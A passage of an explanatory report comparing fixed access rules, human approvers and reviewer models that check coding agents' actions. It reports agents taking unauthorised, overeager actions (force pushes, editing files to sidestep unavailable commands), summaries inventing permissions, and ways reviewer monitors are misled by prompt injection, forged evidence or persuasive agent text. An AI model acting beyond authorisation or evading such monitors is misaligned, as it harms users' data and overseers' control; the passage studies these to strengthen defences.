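They compared this with agents that wrote their own queries. They ran eleven tasks on synthetic data five times in each of eight set-ups, for 440 runs in total. In half of the set-ups the systems received an ordinary question, and in the other half they received the precise meaning. A result counted as exact only if it had the right value and the right supporting records on the original data and on four altered versions. The approved programs produced exact results in all 110 of their runs, while the agents produced none in 330.

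This gap is less impressive than it sounds. All eleven tasks already had approved programs, so the fixed system couldn't fail for lack of one. The agents used small models (8 billion parameters) and returned a final answer in only 55 of 330 runs. Bray and colleagues say larger models or a different set-up might do better.

The 110 successes also include 55 in which no model took part, because the system was given the precise meaning. The other 55 came from running eleven tasks five times each, with the model set to vary its answers as little as possible, so they amount to little more than eleven separate tests of interpretation. By the calculation used for Gemma, eleven successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 24%.

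In five runs, all on the simplest task, an agent got the correct count of 17, but its query labelled the supporting records wrongly and returned nothing instead of zero when there were no matching incidents. Someone who checked only the count would have approved a faulty query.

The study involved only reading data, but the same design could govern actions. If the model mistook "archive" for "delete" in the customer-records example, the policy would start the approved deletion program, and the company would lose 960 records it wanted to keep. It would not lose the forty held records, because the program checks the hold register however the model interprets the request. To get this protection, the company has to write and maintain a program for every kind of request.

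*GROUND* (2026), which describes another system for company data, found a similar division. When code checked which records a user may see, the results were identical across runs, models and machines. The paper warns that results which depend on a model's judgement, such as whether it asks for clarification, may drift from run to run and when providers update their models.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) tests the combination in a system that supports the control room of an electricity grid. With a layer of fixed controls, four different models complied with the approval requirement in all 180 runs where it applied. When the researchers removed the layer and kept the same model, all 45 such runs went ahead without authorisation. That comparison was bound to favour the layer, because the layer contained the mechanism that enforced approval.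 The results do confirm that approval didn't depend on which model the operators used. In four runs without the layer, the figures were properly sourced but answered the wrong question, so a check on their source would have passed them.

### Models that judge what the rules allow

Google Cloud sells a system in which a language model applies rules that companies write in plain English, such as "Allow shipping requests only for addresses that have been previously validated." Before an agent's tool call runs, the model checks it against these rules and what the user asked for, then returns "allow" or "deny". Unlike AWS, Google doesn't translate the English into a policy language, so the model interprets the rules again for each call.

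Google Cloud warns that the phrasing of a rule affects how a model applies it, so it advises companies to write "Disallow" instead of "Try to avoid". Tone has no effect on a numerical limit written in Cedar.

Some of Google's examples don't need a model. One constraint forbids automated refunds of more than $75, which code can check by comparing two numbers. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* includes a sample log entry in which the model approves a refund partly because the order number has the right length. That evaluation used 1,859 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but a line of code could have checked the length without error.

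Checking the user's intent is a better use of a model. If a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent tries to send an e-mail, the model should detect the mismatch. An ordinary permission rule would let the e-mail through, because the agent is allowed to send e-mail. A company could try to list the tools that each request needs, but users can phrase requests in endless ways, and someone or something would still have to interpret them.

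Google presents the model's check as an addition to fixed access controls, which remain in force. An action must pass both checks, and this matters more than their order. If $F$ is the set of actions that the fixed rules allow and $M$ the set that the model allows, only the actions in $F \cap M$ can run. The model can block a permitted action by mistake, but it can't authorise one that the rules forbid. Adding the model therefore can't increase the number of false allows unless the company loosens its fixed rules, for example by giving agents broader permissions because a model is now checking them.

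The system has no third answer that sends a doubtful case to a person. Under the $75 constraint, a customer with a reasonable claim for $89 gets a refusal and an explanation, unless the company has built its own route to a member of staff. To see how many such customers there are, companies can first run the system in a mode that logs the model's verdicts without enforcing them.

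## Do reviewer models miss fewer dangerous actions than people do?

Google's system can't on its own send a doubtful case to a person. How much protection it loses as a result depends on whether people spot dangerous actions better than a model does. In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of the two when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

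Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study measured how they responded to permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

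The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands the testers had approved and allowed six they had refused. The other cells of the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
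| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the model could block a command, they would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is just over half a percentage point more than the model stops alone. A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses, but here the people refused only about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Perhaps the commands that the model missed also looked less dangerous to people.

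The result would be very different if the model could only refer a command to a person, who made the final decision. If people approved the same commands as they did in the study, only 137 (13.0%) would stay blocked, slightly fewer than with no model. People would presumably look harder if they knew a model had flagged the command. Still, a company that lets people overrule its reviewer model shouldn't make that as easy as approving a routine prompt.

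People also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different testers, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through fastest from the start. Even if approval fatigue explains the whole decline, testers early in their sessions still approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fewer prompts or shorter sessions wouldn't have brought people close to auto mode's rate.

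Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions, so the comparison covers only the catch rate. In an earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, so it probably didn't reach 89% just by blocking a lot of commands.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obviously dangerous they were.

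### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in everyday use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from customers who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

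Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which contained severe harm, and the pipeline flagged all 20 in each mode. If it flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. Anthropic published only the percentages, so nobody outside the company can rule out that something similar happened.

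Users also chose their own mode. An engineer who follows Anthropic's advice, as Kunsman does at Gusto, switches to manual approval for work on production systems, where a mistake is more likely to reach severity 7. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. But Claude tends to work for longer stretches in auto mode, which leaves more time for something to go wrong in each session, so the comparison could also overstate the risk of auto mode.

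Using a model as the grader creates a subtler problem. The grader has to decide whether the user asked for an action, which is much the same judgement the classifier made. If both read too much permission into a vague request, the grader will overlook some of the harm that the classifier let through. The comparison supports the same conclusion as the experiment but adds little evidence for it.

### How much the prompt matters

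The 13.6% figure comes from people clicking through routine prompts in an environment where they had nothing to lose. Someone in charge of a real database has more reason to read the command. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which may mean they review plans carefully but approve permission prompts without much thought.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. That may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, but it is a poor sign for companies that hope to solve the problem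 with security training. The developers reported their own habits, and the researchers recruited them through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they are short of time. The paper warns tool makers against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. A product that learns from past approvals could therefore permanently allow a kind of command that the user has approved fifty times without reading it.

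Prompts can also be hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Human review, or the lack of it, was a factor in 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information (some reports are in both groups). A typical prompt shows the command but not what it will do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

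#### An experiment with plain-language prompts

People do much better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment without company sponsorship. In the experiment, 113 people who don't work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

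One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Each prompt described the action in ordinary words, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The session had only 18 prompts, more than a third of which concerned overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command in a long run of good ones.

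The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions helped. The participants also had no real money or data at risk, and some of the overreach was mild. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. But the experiment shows that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on what human reviewers can catch.

In a second group, a model reviewed each action first. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant. The ten were all seven cases of overreach and three actions the user needed. The participants then approved 46.1% of the overreach referred to them. If the model had blocked those ten actions instead, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also the three needed actions.

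With only seven actions, the model's true miss rate could be as high as 35% by the calculation used for Gemma. The more useful finding is that people approved nearly half of the actions it correctly flagged. The prompts described each action in the same words as in the first group. Yan didn't test a prompt that also gave the model's reason for concern, which might have led to more refusals.

The third group set standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreach. As a result, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group with no rules. A rule protects people only if it settles the decision, and most of these participants postponed the decision by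 choosing "ask". The group still felt as much in control as the others did.

#### More time to look

A permission prompt usually interrupts someone in the middle of other work, so giving them more time seems an obvious fix. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people checking finished work rather than answering prompts. Their 36 participants completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes caused a visible failure, and sometimes introduced a defect that passed the automatic checks.

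Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom paid little attention to an agent's work until something went wrong.

This study is about faulty code, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers catch dangerous actions. But a command that deletes the wrong records also looks fine until somebody needs those records. Reviewers who have time but no sign of where to look may spend it on the wrong checks.

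### OpenAI's tests of Auto-review

OpenAI tested its reviewer model without a human group for comparison. The table gives the main results from April 2026, when Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low level of reasoning.

| Test | What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | Share that the reviewer approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Share that it denied | 90.3% |
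| Synthetic prompt injections | Share that it denied | 99.3% |
| Hard version of MonitoringBench | Share of sessions in which it would deny at least one action | 96.1% |

The real requests came from internal Codex sessions in March 2026, and users had already approved them, so the 99.1% measures how often the reviewer agrees with people. Trębacz and colleagues sensibly treat it as a measure of usability, but some of the other 0.9% may be requests that users should have refused.

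The overeager actions included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations, so this result is the most relevant to everyday mistakes. The 99.3% for prompt injection covers attacks that run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI adds the other types, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate drops to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses weren't serious and that the researchers often agreed with the reviewer. That may well be true, but it would mean that some test cases are arguably mislabeled, so the real catch rate could be higher or lower.

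The MonitoringBench result is easier to achieve than it appears because a session counts as caught if the reviewer would deny any action in it. Suppose a session contains five dangerous actions and the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching each one. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it denies at least one is $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%. A reviewer that misses half of all dangerous actions could therefore match OpenAI's score, and it might let the first few run before denying one.

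These figures don't show whether Auto-review is better than auto mode, because the two companies used different test sets. They also don't show directly that Auto-review is better than a person.

### How many dangerous actions get through

A catch rate of 90.3% sounds high, but the number of dangerous actions that get through also depends on how many actions the model reviews and how common the dangerous ones are. If the model reviews $N$ actions, a share $b$ of them is dangerous and the catch rate is $r$, the expected number of false allows is:

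$$M = N \, b \, (1 - r)$$

Suppose one reviewed action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of a million reviewed actions, 1,000 are then dangerous, and the model lets through:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times (1 - 0.903) = 97$$

Reviewers who caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would let through 864 per million reviewed actions. If the model performed as it did in these tests, it would prevent most of the harm that inattentive people allow, but it would still approve a dangerous action about once in every 10,000 approvals. These results depend heavily on the assumption that one in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous, and OpenAI hasn't published the real share. If it is only one in 100,000, the model lets through about one dangerous action per million.

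In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% of actions went to the reviewer, so a million reviews would correspond to nearly 14 million actions. A company that tightened its sandbox would send more actions to the reviewer, while one that loosened it would let more actions run without review.

If the reviewer denies 0.9% of harmless requests, it also makes about 9,000 false blocks per million harmless requests, or ten for every dangerous action it stops. That many false blocks is tolerable as long as the agent can usually find another way to finish the task, but much less so if an engineer had to be woken up to handle each one.

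A reviewer model's false allows may be concentrated in certain kinds of commands. People's lapses are partly random, but a model that misjudges one kind of command is likely to do so in many sessions and at every company that uses the product. This consistency also makes the mistake easier to fix, because a company that finds such a command can write a deny rule that blocks it every time.

### Vague requests and hidden effects

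The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous. Its classifier did worse on the 52 real overeager actions, missing 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. The user had said something like "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), or had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push.

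A person has an advantage here because the user who wrote "clean up the PR" knows whether they meant to include overwriting the shared history, while the classifier has to infer it.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built an independent test of auto mode around such guesses. They wrote 128 requests for software-operations work that made the goal clear but left the exact targets, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

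Some of the misses happened because the classifier didn't review every action. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without review, and 93 of the 253 actions were edits of this kind. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a clean-up job, it often edited the underlying files instead, with much the same effect. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these requests it was slightly more likely to block a harmless action than a dangerous one.

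Ji and colleagues stress that they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so their figures don't contradict Anthropic's. They also tested the product in its first weeks, and Anthropic has since given the classifier a newer model and more context. Nobody has run the same test on people. A user with a clear idea of what they wanted might do well if the prompt listed the actual targets.

Some dangers aren't visible in the command. For example, `make clean` runs whatever steps a project's Makefile lists under `clean`. It might delete temporary files in one folder, and the source code and its entire history in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shall We Approve?* that reviewer models miss such cases because they can't see the effects, and that making the models stricter won't help.

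The Caper system first runs each command in a sandbox with no network connection. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to send data. It then passes a short report to a reviewer model. If the model approves, the system keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the previous state and gives the agent the reason.

To test this, the researchers hid harmful code inside the tools of 102 tasks and paired each task with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. The table shows how often harm occurred in the dangerous tasks and how often each reviewer blocked a harmless twin.

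| | Harm in dangerous tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's reviewer with the report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The last two rows use the same model, so the drop in both kinds of error came from better evidence. Without the report, the model had no basis for treating some actions as more suspicious than others.

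On a separate benchmark of 682 tasks with a wider range of dangers, auto mode left harm in 14.8% of tasks and Caper in 6.7%, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran with no approval step. The small gap between auto mode and no approval may partly reflect a difference in software, because auto mode ran inside Claude Code and the agent without approval did not. The researchers also used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as auto mode's classifier, so the result is better evidence about the design than about the product Anthropic sells.

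A trial run can't undo an e-mail that has already gone out, so Caper cuts off the network. For the customer records, a trial on a copy of the database would list 1,000 deletions, but it wouldn't show the forty legal holds unless something compared that list with the hold register. A human approver would need the same comparison.

### The careful reviewer that nobody has tested

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It tells users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and Wu, Chen and colleagues recommend human review of high-stakes actions even when Caper is in use. Both recommendations assume that a person who is responsible for the system, has time and sees only a few cases will do much better than 13.6%.

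That is a reasonable assumption, but none of these studies tested it. Anthropic's testers had no responsibility for the system, Yan's participants weren't engineers, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more time could be confident and wrong. A company that relies on careful human approval could test its own approvers as Anthropic did, by occasionally mixing a dangerous request that can't run in with the real ones and counting how many people refuse it.

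## Can the reviewing model be misled?

Unlike a fixed rule, a reviewing model can be swayed by the text it reads, some of which may come from the agent it is checking or from an outsider who wants an action approved. This is why a high catch rate doesn't satisfy people who want fixed rules to decide. A rate measured on ordinary mistakes shows how often the model errs when nobody is trying to mislead it, but an attacker can keep trying until something works and then reuse it.

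An attacker can also mislead a reviewer into blocking a harmless action. This error gets less attention than allowing a harmful action, but it could stop a company from paying its suppliers.

### Outside tests of auto mode

Two outside organisations tested auto mode for Anthropic, which published the results in its August 2026 announcement. During a two-week pilot, one of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested it again with other attacks that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

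The unseen attacks are the better test, because Anthropic's changes may have fixed only the weaknesses it was shown. On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for this set. If the rate started at 12% here too, the classifier would first have missed 120 of 1,000 attacks. After the changes, it would have missed 60 of those and about 18 of the other 880, or about 78 in all. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. But a change that helps the classifier catch some attacks can make it miss others, so a company has to repeat the whole test after each update. Anthropic also warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

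Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run the other test, which compared auto mode with Codex's Auto-review. It used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, each run ten times per model. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data or a fraudulent payment. The counts for GPT-5.6 Sol are calculated from the percentages.

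| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Full Access | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

This is a good result for Claude's users, but it is weak evidence about the reviewer. Only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded against the Claude models even without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review had many more attacks to stop, and together with the sandbox it prevented about 69% of those that succeeded under Full Access. Anthropic advises treating the figures as a measurement of the underlying models. Trajectory Labs connected both products to the same browser tools, so the tests did not include the safeguards in the companies'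 own browser extensions.

The test used the versions that were public on 17 July 2026. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may be out of date. The zeros are also less certain than 720 attempts suggest. If the ten runs of each scenario tend to come out alike, the test amounts to 72 attempts, and by the calculation used for Gemma, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%.

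The attacks were new to every model in the test, but their designers had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Attackers who target the current product may do better. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger has found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time. This is compatible with the zeros Trajectory Labs measured, because those are averages over a fixed list of attacks and an attacker needs only one that works.

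### OpenAI's warnings about Auto-review

OpenAI also attacked its own reviewer before relying on it, using people and automated tools. Trębacz and colleagues report that these tests sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands that the user hadn't approved. They are fixing the cases they found, but they don't expect such systems ever to provide deterministic guarantees. They describe Auto-review as a compromise that trades the predictability of traditional security for more flexible judgement.

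Defenders of fixed rules would agree that the reviewing model can occasionally be misled, but they would not accept that risk, at least where a company needs a guarantee. But a developer who would otherwise run Codex in Full Access mode is safer with such a reviewer.

Auto-review does not protect against an agent that hides its intent. Trębacz and colleagues recommend separate monitoring for that risk, but such monitoring can also have weaknesses. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside evaluators found flaws in OpenAI's system in 2026. OpenAI says it has patched them, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

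### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

A company that worries about its reviewer could add a second one. If each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1%. But the same action may be hard for both. Let $p$ be the miss rate of each reviewer and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same actions. The chance that both miss a dangerous action is:

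$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss if their mistakes are unrelated, and the second is the increase due to correlation. With $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the chance is $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$, or 5.5%. The second reviewer catches less than half of what the first misses, though the company may have expected it to catch nine out of ten. With $\rho = 1$, both miss the same 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

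Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports this correlation for its reviewer and any other model. Studies of other tasks suggest it could be high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. If two reviewers' errors also correlated at 0.77, the average for these models, both would miss the same 7.9% of dangerous actions. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because an event that surprises one well-informed forecaster tends to surprise the others, whatever model they use.

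Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. That is discouraging for a company that plans to buy its second reviewer from a competitor, since it would presumably choose one of the most accurate. However, the 60% can't be used as $\rho$ in the formula, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed, and a reviewer that should have blocked an action can only be wrong by allowing it.

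Asking many models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Weaker models may have outvoted stronger ones on some questions, but the models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A company could try to use this by blocking any action that even one reviewer objects to, but it would also block every harmless action that any reviewer misjudged.

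### Models that judge their own work or their family's

In Codex and Claude Code, the agent and the default reviewer come from the same company. This could make the reviewer too lenient, because models tend to prefer text from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers written by all four. An answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

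To measure whether a judge favors answers from its own model family, the researchers kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Looking only at whether the Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers would have made it seem heavily biased, partly because those answers were better. Familiarity may explain some of the preference, since the effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61% once the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge.

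*Play Favorites* (2025) found a similar preference among GPT and Claude judges but not among Llama and Mistral judges. Sensitivity to the order of the answers may be a worse problem. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the judges named a different winner in 55.4% of the comparisons when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. Neither study tested models on approving actions, so a reviewer's bias towards its own family could be larger or smaller in that role.

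*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a reviewer's job by asking ten models to rate the risk or correctness of code changes and other actions. The models tended to rate an action more leniently in the conversation where they had just produced it than in a new one. In one setting, they were five times more likely to approve a code change with a security flaw if they had written it earlier in the same conversation. They also became worse at telling good work from bad. A model scored a working piece of its own code above a faulty one 99% of the time when it rated them in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it wrote and rated the code in a single response.

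More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias, which depended on the conversation. In a new conversation, telling a model that it had written the code hardly changed its ratings. This supports the separate calls that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their reviewers, and counts against designs such as Bandara and colleagues', in which the agent checks itself as it works. (Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which sells a reviewer that uses a separate call.) A separate call removes most of this leniency, but it can't give the reviewer knowledge that the agent lacks.

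The study also found that the bias often disappears when a model rates another model's actions. A company that tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well it will check its own work.

### Different models or different evidence

The usual advice is to use a reviewer from another model family. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested how much this helps when an agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice. Twelve reviewers checked each payment. Each reviewer paired one of four small models with one of three sources: the invoice e-mail, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's website.

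When an attacker falsified one source, only the reviewers that read it were reliably tricked into approving the fraud, and they came from every model family. Across all the attacks, reviewers that shared a source tended to fail together (a rank correlation of 0.70), but there was almost no such correlation for sharing a model family (0.01). A company would therefore gain little by replacing one of its two reviewers with another developer's model if both still read the same invoice.

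Persuasive text from the paying agent did surprisingly little to get frauds approved, even by the small models. It was much more effective at making those models block correct payments. The text had no effect on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra in either direction, and it affected Gemini 4 Argon in only one case. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 45% of the correct payments that the text targeted, a rate similar to that of the small models, so size alone doesn't make a model resistant.

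The strongest models resisted persuasion, but forged evidence deceived even them when they had no other source. A fixed rule has much the same weakness, so this result weakens the contrast between rules and models, though only for this task. The payments were synthetic, and the attacks tailored to Opus came from a search that cost about $76. Zanolini also cites reports by Redwood Research that persuasive text can get harmful actions past monitors of coding agents.

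Zanolini's remedy is to count sources instead of votes. A payment goes through only if the reviewers that approve it have read at least two independent sources. In a test on new data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best voting rule, and both rules let through 0.1% of the frauds. In an earlier pilot, requiring unanimous approval blocked 98.5% of correct payments because misleading a single reviewer was enough to block a payment.

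In the new test, one attack misled ten of the twelve reviewers into blocking correct payments. The two that still approved had both read the invoice, but a forged invoice could have made the same two approve a fraud, so no way of combining the twelve verdicts could distinguish the correct payments from such a fraud. Zanolini had defined failure in advance and reports this as a negative result. Adding a rule engine that compared each payment with the company's supplier record solved the problem for every attack in the study.

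### Limiting what a reviewer reads and can approve

Another defence is to keep misleading text away from the reviewer. Anthropic decided to remove the agent's prose and tool results from what its classifier reads, after a test in which the classifier did worse on overeager actions when they were included. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages, which produced the fewest misses but led the classifier to block actions that users had plainly asked for. When Zanolini hid the agent's explanation of each payment from the small models, the rate of wrongly blocked payments fell to within five percentage points of the rate without any attack.

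As with the forty legal holds, the reviewer also loses useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. The software could take such facts from a trusted system and pass them on as separate fields, without the surrounding text.

Claude Code's agent still reads web pages and files, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning if they seem to contain an attack. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe, mislead the agent and lead to an action that the classifier approves. The classifier never reads the attack itself. Because the probe and the classifier read different material, they are less likely to miss the same attack than two reviewers with the same input.

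Fixed limits that the reviewer can't override reduce the damage when other safeguards fail and the reviewer is misled. If the records agent has no credentials for the payroll system, it can't change someone's salary even if the reviewer approves the change. A company should set these limits on the assumption that the reviewer will sometimes be wrong.

### Rules that receive false data

An attacker can't persuade a fixed rule but can feed it false data. If an employee removes the forty holds from the register, the rule will allow all 1,000 deletions. This is harder than misleading a reviewer model, because the attacker has to change a particular record, and the company can restrict who may edit it and log every change. This protection is much weaker if the agent supplies the data itself, which is why VeriWeave checks the type and source of each document.

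A company can also compare several records. By Zanolini's reasoning, three rule engines that check three independent records can tolerate one forgery, because the other two still give the right answer. Two databases that copy the same supplier file are not independent, so they count as one record.

Zanolini concedes that if every source in the payment task were a structured record, these three engines could do the whole job without a language model. But one source was an e-mail and another a web page, so something would first have to read them.

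## Are summaries and inconsistency flags safe to rely on?

When evidence arrives as an e-mail or a web page, a language model often reads it first and passes on a summary or a warning. Even if someone or something else makes the decision, the model can affect it, because a summary can leave out the fact that mattered and a filter can keep the whole case from reaching a person. An omission from a summary is especially hard to trace afterwards, because the log contains a genuine human approval.

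### Summaries that misstate what is permitted

An agent that works for a long time produces more text than a model can take in at once. Claude Code and Codex handle this by compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far, the software drops most of the earlier history, and the agent continues from the summary. Often nobody reads the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) measures how often such summaries misstate what the agent may do.

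Chu gave small open-weight models synthetic tasks, such as merging duplicate customer records or publishing a report. For each task, a ledger listed which actions were allowed, which were forbidden and which needed a named person's approval. Partway through, the software replaced the agent's history with its own summary, and a new instance of the model continued from there. A rule-based program flagged summaries that might contain errors, and two separate copies of Claude Opus 5.5 read the flagged ones. The table gives the errors that both copies confirmed in one set of new tasks.

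| Model | Summaries | With a restriction the ledger didn't contain | With a false permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The true rates may well be higher, because the readers saw only the flagged summaries. Chu also checked 60 items from another set without AI help and found errors in 12 that the AI readers hadn't confirmed.

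An unsupported restriction usually leads the agent to ask for approval it doesn't need, but a false permission can lead to an unauthorised action. In one case, Ben Mehta, a fictional approver, approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. According to the summary, he had approved it on condition that a maintenance window opened. The new instance renamed the folder in two of four runs. Of the 42 false permissions Chu traced in the new tasks, 18 followed an approval that someone had withdrawn in the text the model was summarising, and 21 followed a remark from someone with no authority to approve anything.

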